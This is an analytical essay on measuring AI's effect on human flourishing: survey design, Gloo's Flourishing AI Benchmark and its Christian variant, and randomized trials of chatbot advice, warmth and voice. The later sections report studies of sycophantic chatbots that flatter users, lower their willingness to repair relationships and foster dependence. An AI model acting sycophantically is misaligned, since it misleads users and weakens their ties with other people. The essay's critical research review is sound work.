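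They also write that many of AI's benefits are instrumental, meaning useful for getting something else, while many of the threats concern things that are good in themselves. That is plausible for software that plans train journeys, but less convincing for companion chatbots, because feeling happier is one of the five ends on their own list. If a housebound widower of 85 enjoys his evenings with a chatbot and would probably spend them in silence otherwise, his enjoyment is as much a good in itself as the friendships other users may lose.

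Finally, even solid evidence that a product harms its average user would not settle whether adults should be free to buy it, so someone could accept all six domains and still reject a general ban. VanderWeele and Teubner already make some distinctions, since they allow that chatbots may help autistic children practise social skills if the chatbots lead them back to other people. Their case looks strongest for teenagers, who are still learning how to be friends, and for products built to keep people talking as long as possible.

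Surveys of users also leave out the effects on people who never open the app. A user's friend may see less of him, and a future girlfriend may be compared with an AI partner that was never tired or busy. Non-users can lose income too, as when AI tools make software engineers redundant. In the case of the failing marriage, the assistant helped the user write to their husband, whose well-being was not measured. Researchers could look for such effects by randomly assigning whole schools or towns and surveying everyone in them, but this costs far more than surveying customers.

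### Adding questions

Surveys could add questions about the missing goods, and questions already exist for several of them, but each addition has a drawback.

Adding questions takes up more of respondents' time. Brain-CODE's *World Health Organization Quality of Life-BREF (WHOQOL-BREF)* allows 10 minutes for 26 items, or about 23 seconds each. At that rate, adding two questions for each of the nine goods would expand the 12-item measure to 30 items, which would take more than 11 minutes instead of under 5. Its makers kept it short so that it would fit into other surveys, and app users have even less patience. People who finish a long survey may also differ from those who give up.

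New questions also need testing. The *Questionnaire by Dimension and with Explanatory Notes* reports that people interviewed for the Global Flourishing Study disagreed widely about which constraints the question on freedom referred to. Some thought of family duties, others of money, work or the restrictions placed on women. The researchers also dropped a statement about being a person of worth from an early draft after some people felt it was immodest to rate themselves.

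Changing the list also makes old and new scores impossible to compare, as with the OECD's revised index. If a user averages 7 across the six domains and scores 4 on a new one for autonomy, her overall average drops to about 6.6 even if nothing in her life has changed.

Researchers can avoid this by keeping the original questions together and scoring the new ones separately. The *WHOQOL-BREF & Disabilities Module* (2011), for example, puts extra questions for people with disabilities alongside the standard form. If the developer instead averages everything into one score, each new domain reduces the weight of the existing ones. Relationships would fall from a sixth of the score with six domains to a fifteenth with fifteen. The Human Flourishing Program already calls the average of its domains "a crude assessment" and usually reports them separately, which would become more important with each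 added domain.

Adding more survey questions would not solve the problem of adaptation either. The housing officer might rate his writing highly because he has forgotten that the assistant does it. Researchers need to test skill and knowledge, at least in a sample of users.

Somebody must also choose which goods to add. Ruan and colleagues want the people affected to help set weights and thresholds, so that the company deploying the system does not decide alone. Those people should also help choose the goods, because a company has an obvious interest in adding those its product improves and leaving out those it damages. Omissions become more dangerous once the score is a target, because a system can then raise its score by sacrificing goods the score leaves out.

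When a developer uses the list as a specification, most of the practical problems with adding to it disappear, because an extra line in a model's instructions takes up no respondent's time and interrupts no data series. The developer could tell the assistant to comment on the housing officer's own draft before offering to write one. But the developer would still have to decide whether the officer can switch this off on a busy day, which depends on how much his skill matters compared with his freedom to give it up.

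## Can the survey domains be turned into a test of model answers?

A developer that writes the survey's domains into a model's instructions needs a way to check whether the model's answers serve them. The company Gloo published a test for this in July 2025, the Flourishing AI Benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many models to compare their scores. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) describes how the test works and reports results for 28 models.

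Gloo provides technology to religious organisations and serves over 100,000 "faith, ministry and nonprofit leaders", according to its *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs Across Key Dimensions*. Gloo built the benchmark with the firm Valkyrie Intelligence and drew on research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Hilliard and colleagues thank VanderWeele, who has reported consulting fees from Gloo.

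### The questions

The benchmark covers the six domains of the 12-item measure and adds a seventh, faith and spirituality. Hilliard and colleagues report that more than 75% of its 1,229 questions are multiple-choice, though the percentages they list for each domain add up to only 69%. At least 60% of all the questions come from MMLU, a general-knowledge test that AI researchers have used since 2020 to compare language models. Others come from a practice exam for marriage therapists and a personal finance quiz.

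The remaining questions call for a written answer. A language model generated most of these, some from papers about the Global Flourishing Study and some by rewording exam questions as requests for advice. People wrote the questions about faith. Hilliard and colleagues say the mix mainly reflects "what was readily available", not an ideal test.

Set beside the survey, the questions look like this:

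| Domain | The survey: people report | The benchmark: a multiple-choice question | The benchmark: a question with a written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | How good their own health is | Which hormone links obesity to endometrial cancer | How to manage mood swings that are getting worse |
| Relationships | How content they are with their relationships | How best to understand social institutions | How to tell if one is isolating oneself too much |
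| Financial security | How often they worry about bills | Whether stock prices rise before, with or after GDP | Whether to pay off debt or save |
| Meaning | Whether they understand their purpose | What morality requires according to Kant | How life can have meaning during suffering |
| Character | Whether they always act to promote good | Whether helping a friend escape prison is clearly wrong | What to do after damaging a neighbour's property |

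### How a judge model scores an answer

Another language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, grades the written answers, instructed to act as an expert in one dimension, for example a financial professional. It first checks whether an answer is relevant to that dimension. If so, it answers 25 weighted yes-or-no questions about the response, and a formula converts the total to a score from 0 to 100.

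An answer that promotes harmful behaviour loses 100 points, which always brings the score to 0. The largest rewards, 12 points altogether, go to answers that mention the dimension's principles and agree with most of them. The published rubric doesn't list those principles.

Suppose a user asks how to build good credit, and the model gives a short, practical answer that considers the long term and agrees with nearly all the principles of financial stability. The answer earns 0.25 for being concise, 0.25 for being actionable, 1 for the long term and the full 12 for principles. The formula divides this total of 13.5 by 32.5, which gives a score of about 42 out of 100. Most people asking about credit would probably prefer this short answer, but to score much higher it would have to show more compassion than a trained professional would, strengthen the user's friendships, deepen their sense of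 purpose and invite them into a "broader narrative".

The rubric also has a small error somewhere. The positive weights add up to 30.25, not the 32.5 that Hilliard and colleagues give as the maximum, so a perfect answer would score only 93. The highest average any model got for its written answers in any dimension was in fact 92.

The relevance step causes a different problem, because the judge decides relevance from the answer alone. Suppose a man with children asks whether to take a better-paid job in another city, and the model discusses only the salary. The relationships judge marks the answer irrelevant and gives it no score, so the model isn't penalized for ignoring his children. A model that mentioned them briefly could get a low score. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a complete answer from an incomplete one in cases like this.

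### From 21 scores to one

Each dimension gets three scores. The objective score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly, and the subjective score is the average grade for its written answers in that dimension. The tangential score is the average grade that the dimension's judge gave to relevant answers from other dimensions, such as financial advice that touches on marriage.

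The benchmark combines these with geometric means, which multiply the scores and take a root instead of adding and dividing:

$$D = \sqrt[3]{O \times S \times T} \qquad\qquad \text{Overall} = \sqrt[7]{D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_7}$$

OpenAI's o3, the best model in the first edition, scored 74, 43 and 25 on the three parts of the faith dimension. The geometric mean of these scores, which is the cube root of their product (79,550), is 43, and their ordinary average is 47. The model's scores on the seven dimensions were 87 for character, 79 for relationships, 43 for faith, 88 for finances, 68 for happiness, 66 for meaning and 83 for health. Their geometric mean is 72, and their ordinary average is about 73.

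A geometric mean pulls the result towards the lowest score. Here it is less than two points below the ordinary average, but the gap is larger when one score is very low. If o3 had scored 10 on faith, its overall result would have been 58, compared with an ordinary average of 69.

A model can make up for a weak dimension with a strong one unless the weak score is 0. For example, if o3's faith score fell from 43 to 40, a rise in its finance score from 88 to about 95 would cancel the loss. Hilliard and colleagues therefore overstate the point when they write that models "cannot compensate" in this way.

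Individual questions are also weighted unevenly. The character set has about 268 multiple-choice questions and the happiness set has 27, but both sets count equally in the result, so each happiness question carries about ten times as much weight as each character question.

### Results from three editions

Gloo has published three rounds of results. The second appeared in its *Flourishing AI Insights Report* (2025) and the third in its *FAI Insights Report* (2026). The 2026 report came out in June and was still the latest edition in November, according to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative*. The table gives the averages across all models in each round.

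| | July 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 28 | 20 | 36 |
| Questions | 1,229 | 807 | 807 |
| Best overall score | 72 | 85 | 84 |
| Finances | 81 | 83 | 84 |
| Health | 72 | 80 | 81 |
| Relationships | 67 | 84 | 84 |
| Happiness | 65 | 82 | 82 |
| Character | 58 | 66 | 70 |
| Meaning | 56 | 74 | 74 |
| Faith | 35 | 79 | 80 |

In July 2025, overall scores ranged from 44 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, to 72 for o3, with an average of 60. (Gloo's later publications give the range as "high 40s to high 80s", which doesn't match the original table.) No model reached 90, the score that Hilliard and colleagues treat as strong alignment with flourishing. They call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and it isn't based on any measure of how well users are doing.

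Scores were much higher by December. A change in the test is a likelier explanation than the one Gloo gave, which was steady progress in the models' reasoning, safety and practical guidance. Five models with the same names appear in both rounds, and all of them gained 12 to 15 points. For instance, o3 went from 72 to 84 and GPT-4o mini from 53 to 65.

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of human experts found too many multiple-choice questions in the first edition, especially on faith and character, where they fit badly. Gloo then cut the set to 807 questions, 57% of which require written answers. This probably made it a better test. It also removed the first edition's most striking finding, because the average score for faith more than doubled and was no longer the lowest.

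The June round used the same setup as December, so comparing the five models that Gloo lists as tested both times gives some idea of how stable the scores are. Two Claude models from Anthropic and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B got the same overall scores both times. GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B each fell from 83 to 79.

Some individual results changed more than the totals. GPT-5.1 answered 83% of the multiple-choice questions on character correctly in December but only 37% in June, and Gloo gives no reason. The scores for several of GPT OSS 120B's answers on faith rose from 0 to the 70s and 80s. Gloo describes this as the model improving, but OpenAI released that model for anyone to download, and a downloaded model doesn't change, so chance, a different hosting setup or a change in the judge is more likely. The faith judge also rated 39% of the model's answers from other dimensions as relevant,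 up from 24%, and Gloo says it is unsure why.

Hilliard and colleagues ran each model only once. Given the June results, a gap of one or two points, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash's 68 against Grok 3's 67, is no reason to prefer one model to the other.

### What the scores measure

The benchmark keeps the domain names from the 12-item measure, but its questions and scoring rule are different, and a model answers the questions instead of a person. If an instrument is valid only for a particular purpose, as Larroulet Philippi argues, the evidence that the 12-item measure is valid doesn't apply to the benchmark. Gloo nevertheless describes the benchmark on its website as resting on "seven empirically validated dimensions", which it credits to the Global Flourishing Study and Harvard.

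The first edition seems to have measured general knowledge more than anything else. Llama 3.2 1B came last, 28 points behind o3, but the judge liked its advice nearly as much:

| | o3 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Health, multiple-choice | 78 | 23 |
| Health, written answers | 92 | 88 |
| Finances, multiple-choice | 94 | 26 |
| Finances, written answers | 89 | 78 |
| Happiness, multiple-choice | 89 | 41 |
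| Happiness, written answers | 56 | 58 |

With four options per question, guessing would get about 25% right. Llama 3.2 1B did no better than that on health, yet the judge gave its health advice 88, slightly above the average for all the models. The judge may well be rewarding a caring tone and a tidy list of suggestions, whether or not the advice is correct, although a model can give sound advice about stiff joints without knowing much anatomy.

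The multiple-choice scores for character are odd too. GPT-4o mini got 6% and seven other models got between 9% and 12%, far worse than guessing. A confusing question format would explain this better than bad character, especially since the judge rated all these models' written answers on character highly. Gloo recognises that models do unusually badly on this set and plans to improve it.

Most importantly, nobody measured any user's well-being. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that flourishing is gradual and that only a study that follows people over time could show whether the models' advice helps them. In a publication checklist, Skytland and colleagues answer "No" to whether their work involved human subjects. Gloo's marketing piece *We Tested 24 AI Models for Human Flourishing. Not One Passed* is less careful and calls the test a "benchmark built for human outcomes",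 although the test includes no data on human outcomes.

Each question is also a single message, so the benchmark would miss the harm that a month of comforting replies can gradually do. Hilliard and colleagues list this format among their limitations and suspect that models give worse answers as conversations get longer.

### Checking the judge

A language model may favour answers from its own family, and both GPT-4o mini and the winner of the first edition are OpenAI models. Hilliard and colleagues raise this possibility and describe the research on it as mixed. Their results show no obvious favouritism, since GPT-4o mini's overall score of 53 was among the lowest and its written answers were about average.

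Skytland and colleagues planned to compare the judge's scores with those of human experts, but instead had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini grade a sample of the same answers. Both ranked the models in much the same order, which rules out some kinds of random error. But two models from the same company could easily favor the same kind of answer, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

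Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues from MIT and several other universities did use human experts in a later benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. Ten models held 48,540 conversations with simulated users, and a judge model checked the conversations for specific helpful or harmful behaviours. Experts reviewed some of the cases, and the majority agreed with the judge 83.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667. That is reasonably good, though experts would still reverse about one judgement in six.

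ImpactBench also tests whether a model supports the user's own learning and skills, which the 12-item measure omits. The models did worst in this area, showing the desirable behaviours in only 45.9% of tests. The housing officer whose letters the assistant now writes would be a good test case. But ImpactBench's users are simulated, so it can't establish that the behaviours experts approve of make anyone's life better.

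### Faith as a seventh dimension

VanderWeele's measure has no domain for faith. He considers religious community a pathway to flourishing, like family, work and education, rather than a part of it. Hilliard and colleagues report his view accurately but add a faith dimension anyway, for two reasons.

The first is Barna's finding that people with an active faith and a church tend to flourish more in other parts of life. Even if faith causes this, the argument is weak, because the scores for happiness and relationships already include faith's effect on them, and a separate faith dimension would count it twice. The same argument could justify separate dimensions for marriage and education.

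Their other, better reason is that many religious people consider communion with God central to a good life whatever else it brings, so an instrument that ignores it leaves out what these people care about most. That is a reason to count faith for people who have it, but it doesn't meet VanderWeele's requirement that a domain be something nearly everyone wants. The benchmark still counts the faith dimension in every model's score, whoever the users are.

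The addition made a large difference to the first results. Without faith, o3's geometric mean would have been 78 instead of 72.

### The same questions, judged by Christian standards

In December 2025, Gloo introduced a Christian version of the benchmark. It uses the same 807 questions and combines scores in the same way, but the judges act as Christian experts and their criteria reflect Christian teaching. Skytland and colleagues based the criteria on beliefs that Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant Christians share, and avoided topics on which the churches disagree.

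All 20 models scored lower on the Christian version than on the general one. The average fell from 78 to 61, with a drop of 31 points for faith but only 5 for health. The ranking also changed, with xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 falling from joint first to joint eighth.

One sample question comes from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model answer presents forgiveness as good for one's own healing and suggests keeping a journal, seeing a therapist and allowing time. It does well on the general version but badly on the Christian one, because it treats forgiveness as a way to feel better. The answer that does well on the Christian version cites Ephesians and recommends prayer and perhaps a pastor or counsellor. Both answers are kind and explain that forgiving someone doesn't require immediate reconciliation.

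Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models are not neutral. They call the models' default "Procedural Secularism", which avoids theological claims and relies on the language of therapy and personal choice. The sample answers support this, and a therapeutic answer also takes a side on what forgiveness is for.

The 17-point drop is weaker evidence, because any rubric that demands one tradition's vocabulary would probably lower the scores of models that answer in general terms. A Buddhist or Muslim version would show how much of the drop is particular to Christianity, and Skytland and colleagues propose such versions as future work. (Gloo's *Flourishing AI* (2025) gives Protestant and Catholic as its examples of further traditions.) They also leave open what would happen if a developer told the model to respond from a Christian perspective. If that instruction recovered most of the points,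 the models would be able to discuss Christianity well and lack only a reason to bring it up.

The person struggling to forgive a friend gives no hint of their religion. A devout Christian may find the first answer shallow, and an atheist may find the second presumptuous. A good assistant could ask, or offer both. A benchmark that scores a single reply to an unknown person can't measure whether the reply suits that person, so the choice of judge determines which users the replies are scored for.

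Gloo also has a commercial interest in the results. It reports that its own models, which it trained on Christian material, scored 72 to 85 on faith, while no closed commercial model scored above 59. Gloo presents this as a benefit of its training. The scores show that the training worked as intended, but a model trained on Christian material was always likely to score well with a judge using Christian criteria.

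By June 2026, the average gap between the versions had narrowed, though Gloo warns that this may only reflect a different selection of models. Gloo also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 family lost the least on the Christian version, but its figures only partly support this. GPT-5.2 lost 4 points, while GPT-5.1 lost 15. GPT-5.2's Christian score rose from 66 in December to 78 in June, but Gloo doesn't explain the rise or list GPT-5.2 among the models it tested both times.

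A consortium of six religious universities, including Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, instead wants to improve how AI represents all religions without favouring one, according to Church News' *Elder Gong proposes a new test for AI* (2026). People can agree much more easily on whether a model describes Judaism accurately than on whether its advice about forgiveness should mention God.

### The case for a starting point

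Hilliard and colleagues call the benchmark "a starting point rather than a definitive solution". They argue that most tests of AI models measure either ability or the avoidance of harm, so developers have little reason to work on making their models benefit people. They invited criticism and published the rubric and sample questions, without which most of the problems described here could not have been found.

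A benchmark also has an advantage over a survey of users because a developer can run it in a day, before anyone has used the model. It could help catch a model that gives reckless financial advice. For that purpose, a score for each dimension is more useful than the total, and a few hundred answers graded by human experts would be more useful than either.

Later editions are harder to check because Skytland and colleagues report dimension scores but not the three components behind them, so outsiders can't repeat the o3 calculation for a newer model. They withhold the components so that developers can't train models to do well on particular parts of the test. That is a reasonable worry, and vetted researchers can request the figures. But withholding them weakens one of the main arguments for borrowing a public instrument, which was that anyone could inspect it.

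### A study that would validate it

To validate the benchmark, researchers would have to test whether models with higher scores leave their users better off. The obvious design is a randomized trial that assigns users to different models and checks whether the models' benchmark scores predict changes in users' answers to the 12 items.

This needs many models as well as many users. With only two models, the better result might be due to speed, price or a more pleasant manner rather than anything the benchmark measures. With ten models, the study would have only ten data points, however many people took part, and the correlation would have to be above about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

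A cheaper study would take one model, write instructions that raise its benchmark score from, for example, 65 to 80, and randomly assign users to the original or the otherwise identical adjusted version. With 1,000 users in each group, and survey scores that vary as much as those of Americans in the Global Flourishing Study, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 points on the scale from 0 to 10. If users of the adjusted version scored no higher on the survey, developers would have little reason to care about the benchmark score.

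For the Christian version, researchers would also need to run the same experiment with both Christian and non-religious users and add questions about their spiritual lives. If answers with higher Christian scores helped the Christians but did nothing for the others, or annoyed them, a developer would have good reason to let users choose the tradition. Gloo says that most of its open research questions "need data only a live deployment produces".

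## What have trials found when users' well-being is measured?

Gloo scored language models' answers without surveying anyone who had received them. Other researchers have randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to different ways of using one, and then surveyed their well-being. In most of these trials, well-being barely changed, even though people often liked the chatbot, trusted it and acted on its advice.

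None of the five main studies reports using the WHOQOL or the 12-item measure, and the Better Life Index has no scores for individuals. The researchers mostly used short questionnaires on mood, depression, anxiety and loneliness, which cover much less of a person's life.

### Advice about personal problems

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most had one 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked with the model about their hobbies. About 95% of participants answered another survey two to three weeks later.

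By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. More than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including the WHO-5 and standard ones for depression and anxiety, into a single well-being score. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had lost 0.09 points relative to the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03, roughly the range of values that fit the data). At the follow-up, there was no clear difference between the groups (−0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04).

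People who followed the advice improved 0.11 points more than people who ignored it. In the hobby group, people who followed the model's suggestions also improved more than those who didn't, by 0.17 points. A likely explanation is that people who are ready to change something in their lives both take advice and feel better. The 0.11-point difference is therefore not proof that the advice works, though a company could easily present it that way.

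Giving GPT-4o the person's background and survey answers helped a little. With these details, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those given generic advice. Well-being at the follow-up was also 0.05 points higher (0.01 to 0.08) than with generic advice, but no higher than in the hobby group.

The paper's full title adds that the advice "does not improve their well-being", which goes slightly beyond the evidence. Everyone in the trial talked with GPT-4o, so if a pleasant chat about gardening improves people's well-being for two weeks, the advice may have done so too.

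### Warm and cold chatbots

A single conversation gives people little exposure to a chatbot. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with one for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and adjusted its internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in building a relationship. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their personal lives or British politics, and gave the model a memory of earlier conversations in half the cases.

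After a month, emotional health was the same with warm and cold versions of the AI. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) on a score that mostly combined depression, anxiety and the WHO-5. The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Memory made no difference to either outcome.

The warm versions made people more attached. On scales from 0 to 100, people who used them were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and rated themselves 5.8 points (3.2 to 8.5) more likely to seek an AI's company in the future.

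Discussing their personal lives with the chatbot for a month left people with slightly lower emotional health than discussing politics did, by 0.06 standard deviations (−0.11 to −0.01). To find out whether the personal conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked with the chatbot only once. The personal group scored about the same as the one-time users (0.01 higher, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07), while the politics group scored 0.09 higher than them.

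It would be surprising if debating policy with a chatbot for a month did people more good than talking about their troubles, and the evidence that it did is weak because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the long or the short study. The interval printed for the politics group, 0.08 to 0.25, doesn't fit the estimate of 0.09 and is probably a misprint.

### Voice, text and time spent

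In a 2025 study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so, as Fang and colleagues point out, holidays or the season could explain both changes.

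On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used the neutral voice scored 0.04 points lower than people who used text (p = 0.005), and people who used the expressive voice scored 0.03 points lower (p = 0.02). Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than open-ended ones, but 0.06 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (on a scale from 1 to 5).

These differences are tiny, and they come from an analysis that adjusts for how long people talked. This adjustment is a problem because the voice affected how long they talked, which was 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Random assignment was meant to make the groups alike, but voice and text users who talked equally long may differ in other ways.

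People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less and depended on it more. They chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have talked more. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum, so we can learn little from the trial about someone like the woman with the failing marriage, who talked with an assistant almost every evening because she wanted to.

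### Chatbots that agree with everything

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement or flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how sycophancy affects users.

An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the details of two of the experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was willing to disagree. The differences, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

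| After talking with the sycophantic chatbot | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Rating of the chatbot's answers | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. But Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions straight after one conversation, and did not measure well-being or follow up with participants later. Being less willing to apologise isn't always bad for a person either, since someone who has spent years apologising to a bully might be better off apologising less.

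Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) measured longer-term effects in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot sessions. Participants assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so flattery was more likely to do harm than it would be in an ordinary month.

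At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.35.

The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. But the neutral group felt clearly better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, while the sycophantic group felt almost equally understood by both. The sycophantic group seems to have recalibrated its standards, which is close to what VanderWeele and Teubner feared companion chatbots would make people do. Another possible explanation is that flattery makes people think worse of whoever they are in conflict with. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on another 1,099 people and found no sign of it after one conversation.

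The result is tentative because social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The sycophantic and neutral groups differed on only one of the trial's four primary outcomes, people's inclination to take personal problems to the chatbot rather than to friends and family. The chatbot's style made no difference to how good or bad people generally felt.

The group without chatbot sessions could have helped show whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one, which the other trials can't show. But Ruan and colleagues note that the paper mainly compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. People in the no-chatbot group also filled in only the first and last surveys, and presumably kept using whatever AI they already used.

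### The trials side by side

| | People | Model | Comparison | Length | Outcome measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | Personal advice or a chat about hobbies | One conversation, follow-up after 2 to 3 weeks | WHO-5, PHQ (depression), GAD (anxiety), PANAS (mood) and six others |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Llama 3.1 70B, adjusted | Warm or cold, personal or political, memory or none | Four weeks | WHO-5, PHQ-GAD-4, UCLA-8 (loneliness), Lubben-6 (social contact) |
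| Fang and colleagues | 981 | GPT-4o | Text or voice, kind of topic | Four weeks | ULS-8 (loneliness), scales of social contact, dependence and problematic use |
| Cheng and colleagues, live experiment | 800 | A custom chatbot | Sycophantic or not | One conversation, no follow-up | Ratings of the conflict and the chatbot, none of well-being |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | GPT-4o, November 2024 version | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no sessions | Three weeks | Social satisfaction, mood, feeling understood |

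People now use much newer models than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024. This matters most for the advice trial, because a better model might give advice that helps more. It matters less for the trials that varied a chatbot's manner, since a flattering reply probably feels much the same whichever model writes it. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models became steadily warmer over that period. The typical 2025 model was warmer than the unadjusted version in their trial but less warm than the moderately warm version, which people became most attached to.

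### How to read a result of zero

A trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one, and the width of the interval around its estimate helps to show whether it was. The interval for warm and cold chatbots was very narrow, −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any effect of warmth on average emotional health over those four weeks was very small. If the same held for American scores on the 12-item measure, 0.05 standard deviations would be about 0.08 points, roughly an eighth of the gap between employed and unemployed people in the Global Flourishing Study. With only 50 people in each group and no adjustment for how they started out, the interval would have been about −0.4 to 0.4, and a result of zero would have been almost uninformative.

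But this zero applies only to warm chatbots compared with cold ones. Both might have helped people, or harmed them, by the same amount.

The trials may also have been too short. A single 20-minute session is little to judge a chatbot by, and friendships may take longer than four weeks to fade. An effect that takes a year to build up would not appear in any of these studies. Only the advice trial and the short study by Kirk and colleagues report surveying people again some time after they had stopped using the chatbot.

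A third possibility is that the questionnaires can't detect the change. There is some evidence against this. The scales that showed no effect of warmth did detect the small difference between personal and political topics, and in the advice trial the combined score fell right after people discussed their problems. That fall is a little suspicious, though, because the WHO-5 and the usual depression questionnaires cover the past two weeks, which a 20-minute conversation can't have changed. Either the fall came entirely from the questions about current mood, or people's mood affected their other answers.

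Researchers could check whether the well-being survey detects improvement by adding a trial group that gets therapy already known to help.

Even a responsive questionnaire would miss losses it doesn't ask about, such as the housing officer's writing skills.

An average effect of zero can also hide harm to a minority. Luettgau and colleagues checked for this by counting the people whose depression or anxiety rose past a clinical threshold. About 6% to 8% did, with no clear difference between the groups. But if the nine groups were equal in size, the hobby group had only about 250 people, so a rise from 7% to 10% could easily have gone unnoticed.

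### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a developer wants to find out whether a new version of its assistant changes users' average well-being by 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Even a change that small can matter. An average loss of 0.1 could mean that one user in 20 lost 2 points while the rest stayed the same, which would be a lot of people for a product with millions of users.

If the standard deviation is 2, the effect is *d* = 0.1 / 2 = 0.05 standard deviations. The number of people needed in each group is

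$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{0.0025} \approx 6{,}300$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The trial would therefore need about 12,600 people. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial of personalised chatbots, designed to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations with a target of 380 people per group. In the trial, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot over five days. The trial measured closeness to the AI, reliance on it and regret about sharing information, and an effect of 0.30 is plausible for outcomes like these. For well-being, an effect of that size would be 0.6 points on the developer's scale, far more than most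 people would expect from five days of chatting.

The developer can reduce the number of participants needed by surveying everyone at the start and adjusting for their first answers. If the first and last scores correlate at *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, which is realistic over about a month, about 3,200 people per group would be enough. This adjustment is probably why the interval for warm and cold chatbots was about half as wide as the number of participants alone would suggest. Over a year the correlation would be lower, so the adjustment would help less.

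Few academics could afford a trial of this size. At the rates Akbulut and colleagues paid, paying 12,600 participants for five days would cost about $700,000, before other expenses. A large provider could run the trial much more cheaply by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of its assistant, as companies often do with new features. If one user in ten agreed to take part, and half of those answered again six months later, the company would have to invite about 250,000 people.

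The developer should also look at the domains separately. If an assistant lowered people's relationship scores by 0.3 points and changed nothing else, the average of all 12 items would fall by only 0.05. Even the trial with 12,600 people would probably miss that drop, although the damage to relationships would be fairly large.

### When people like what doesn't help them

Anderson and colleagues cite the advice trial and the experiments on sycophancy to argue that what users approve of can differ from what benefits them in the long run. The trials give good support to a modest version of this claim, which is that users' approval is poor evidence that they have benefited. In the advice trial, people who followed the model's suggestions said they felt better for it, but people who followed suggestions about their hobbies said so just as strongly.

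There is much less evidence that people prefer chatbots that leave them worse off. Cheng and colleagues did not measure well-being, so the best evidence is from Ibrahim and colleagues. People who talked with the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful than the other groups found theirs, and felt better after each conversation. But they ended up less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best, and were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. The loss of social satisfaction was small, and another trial would need to confirm it.

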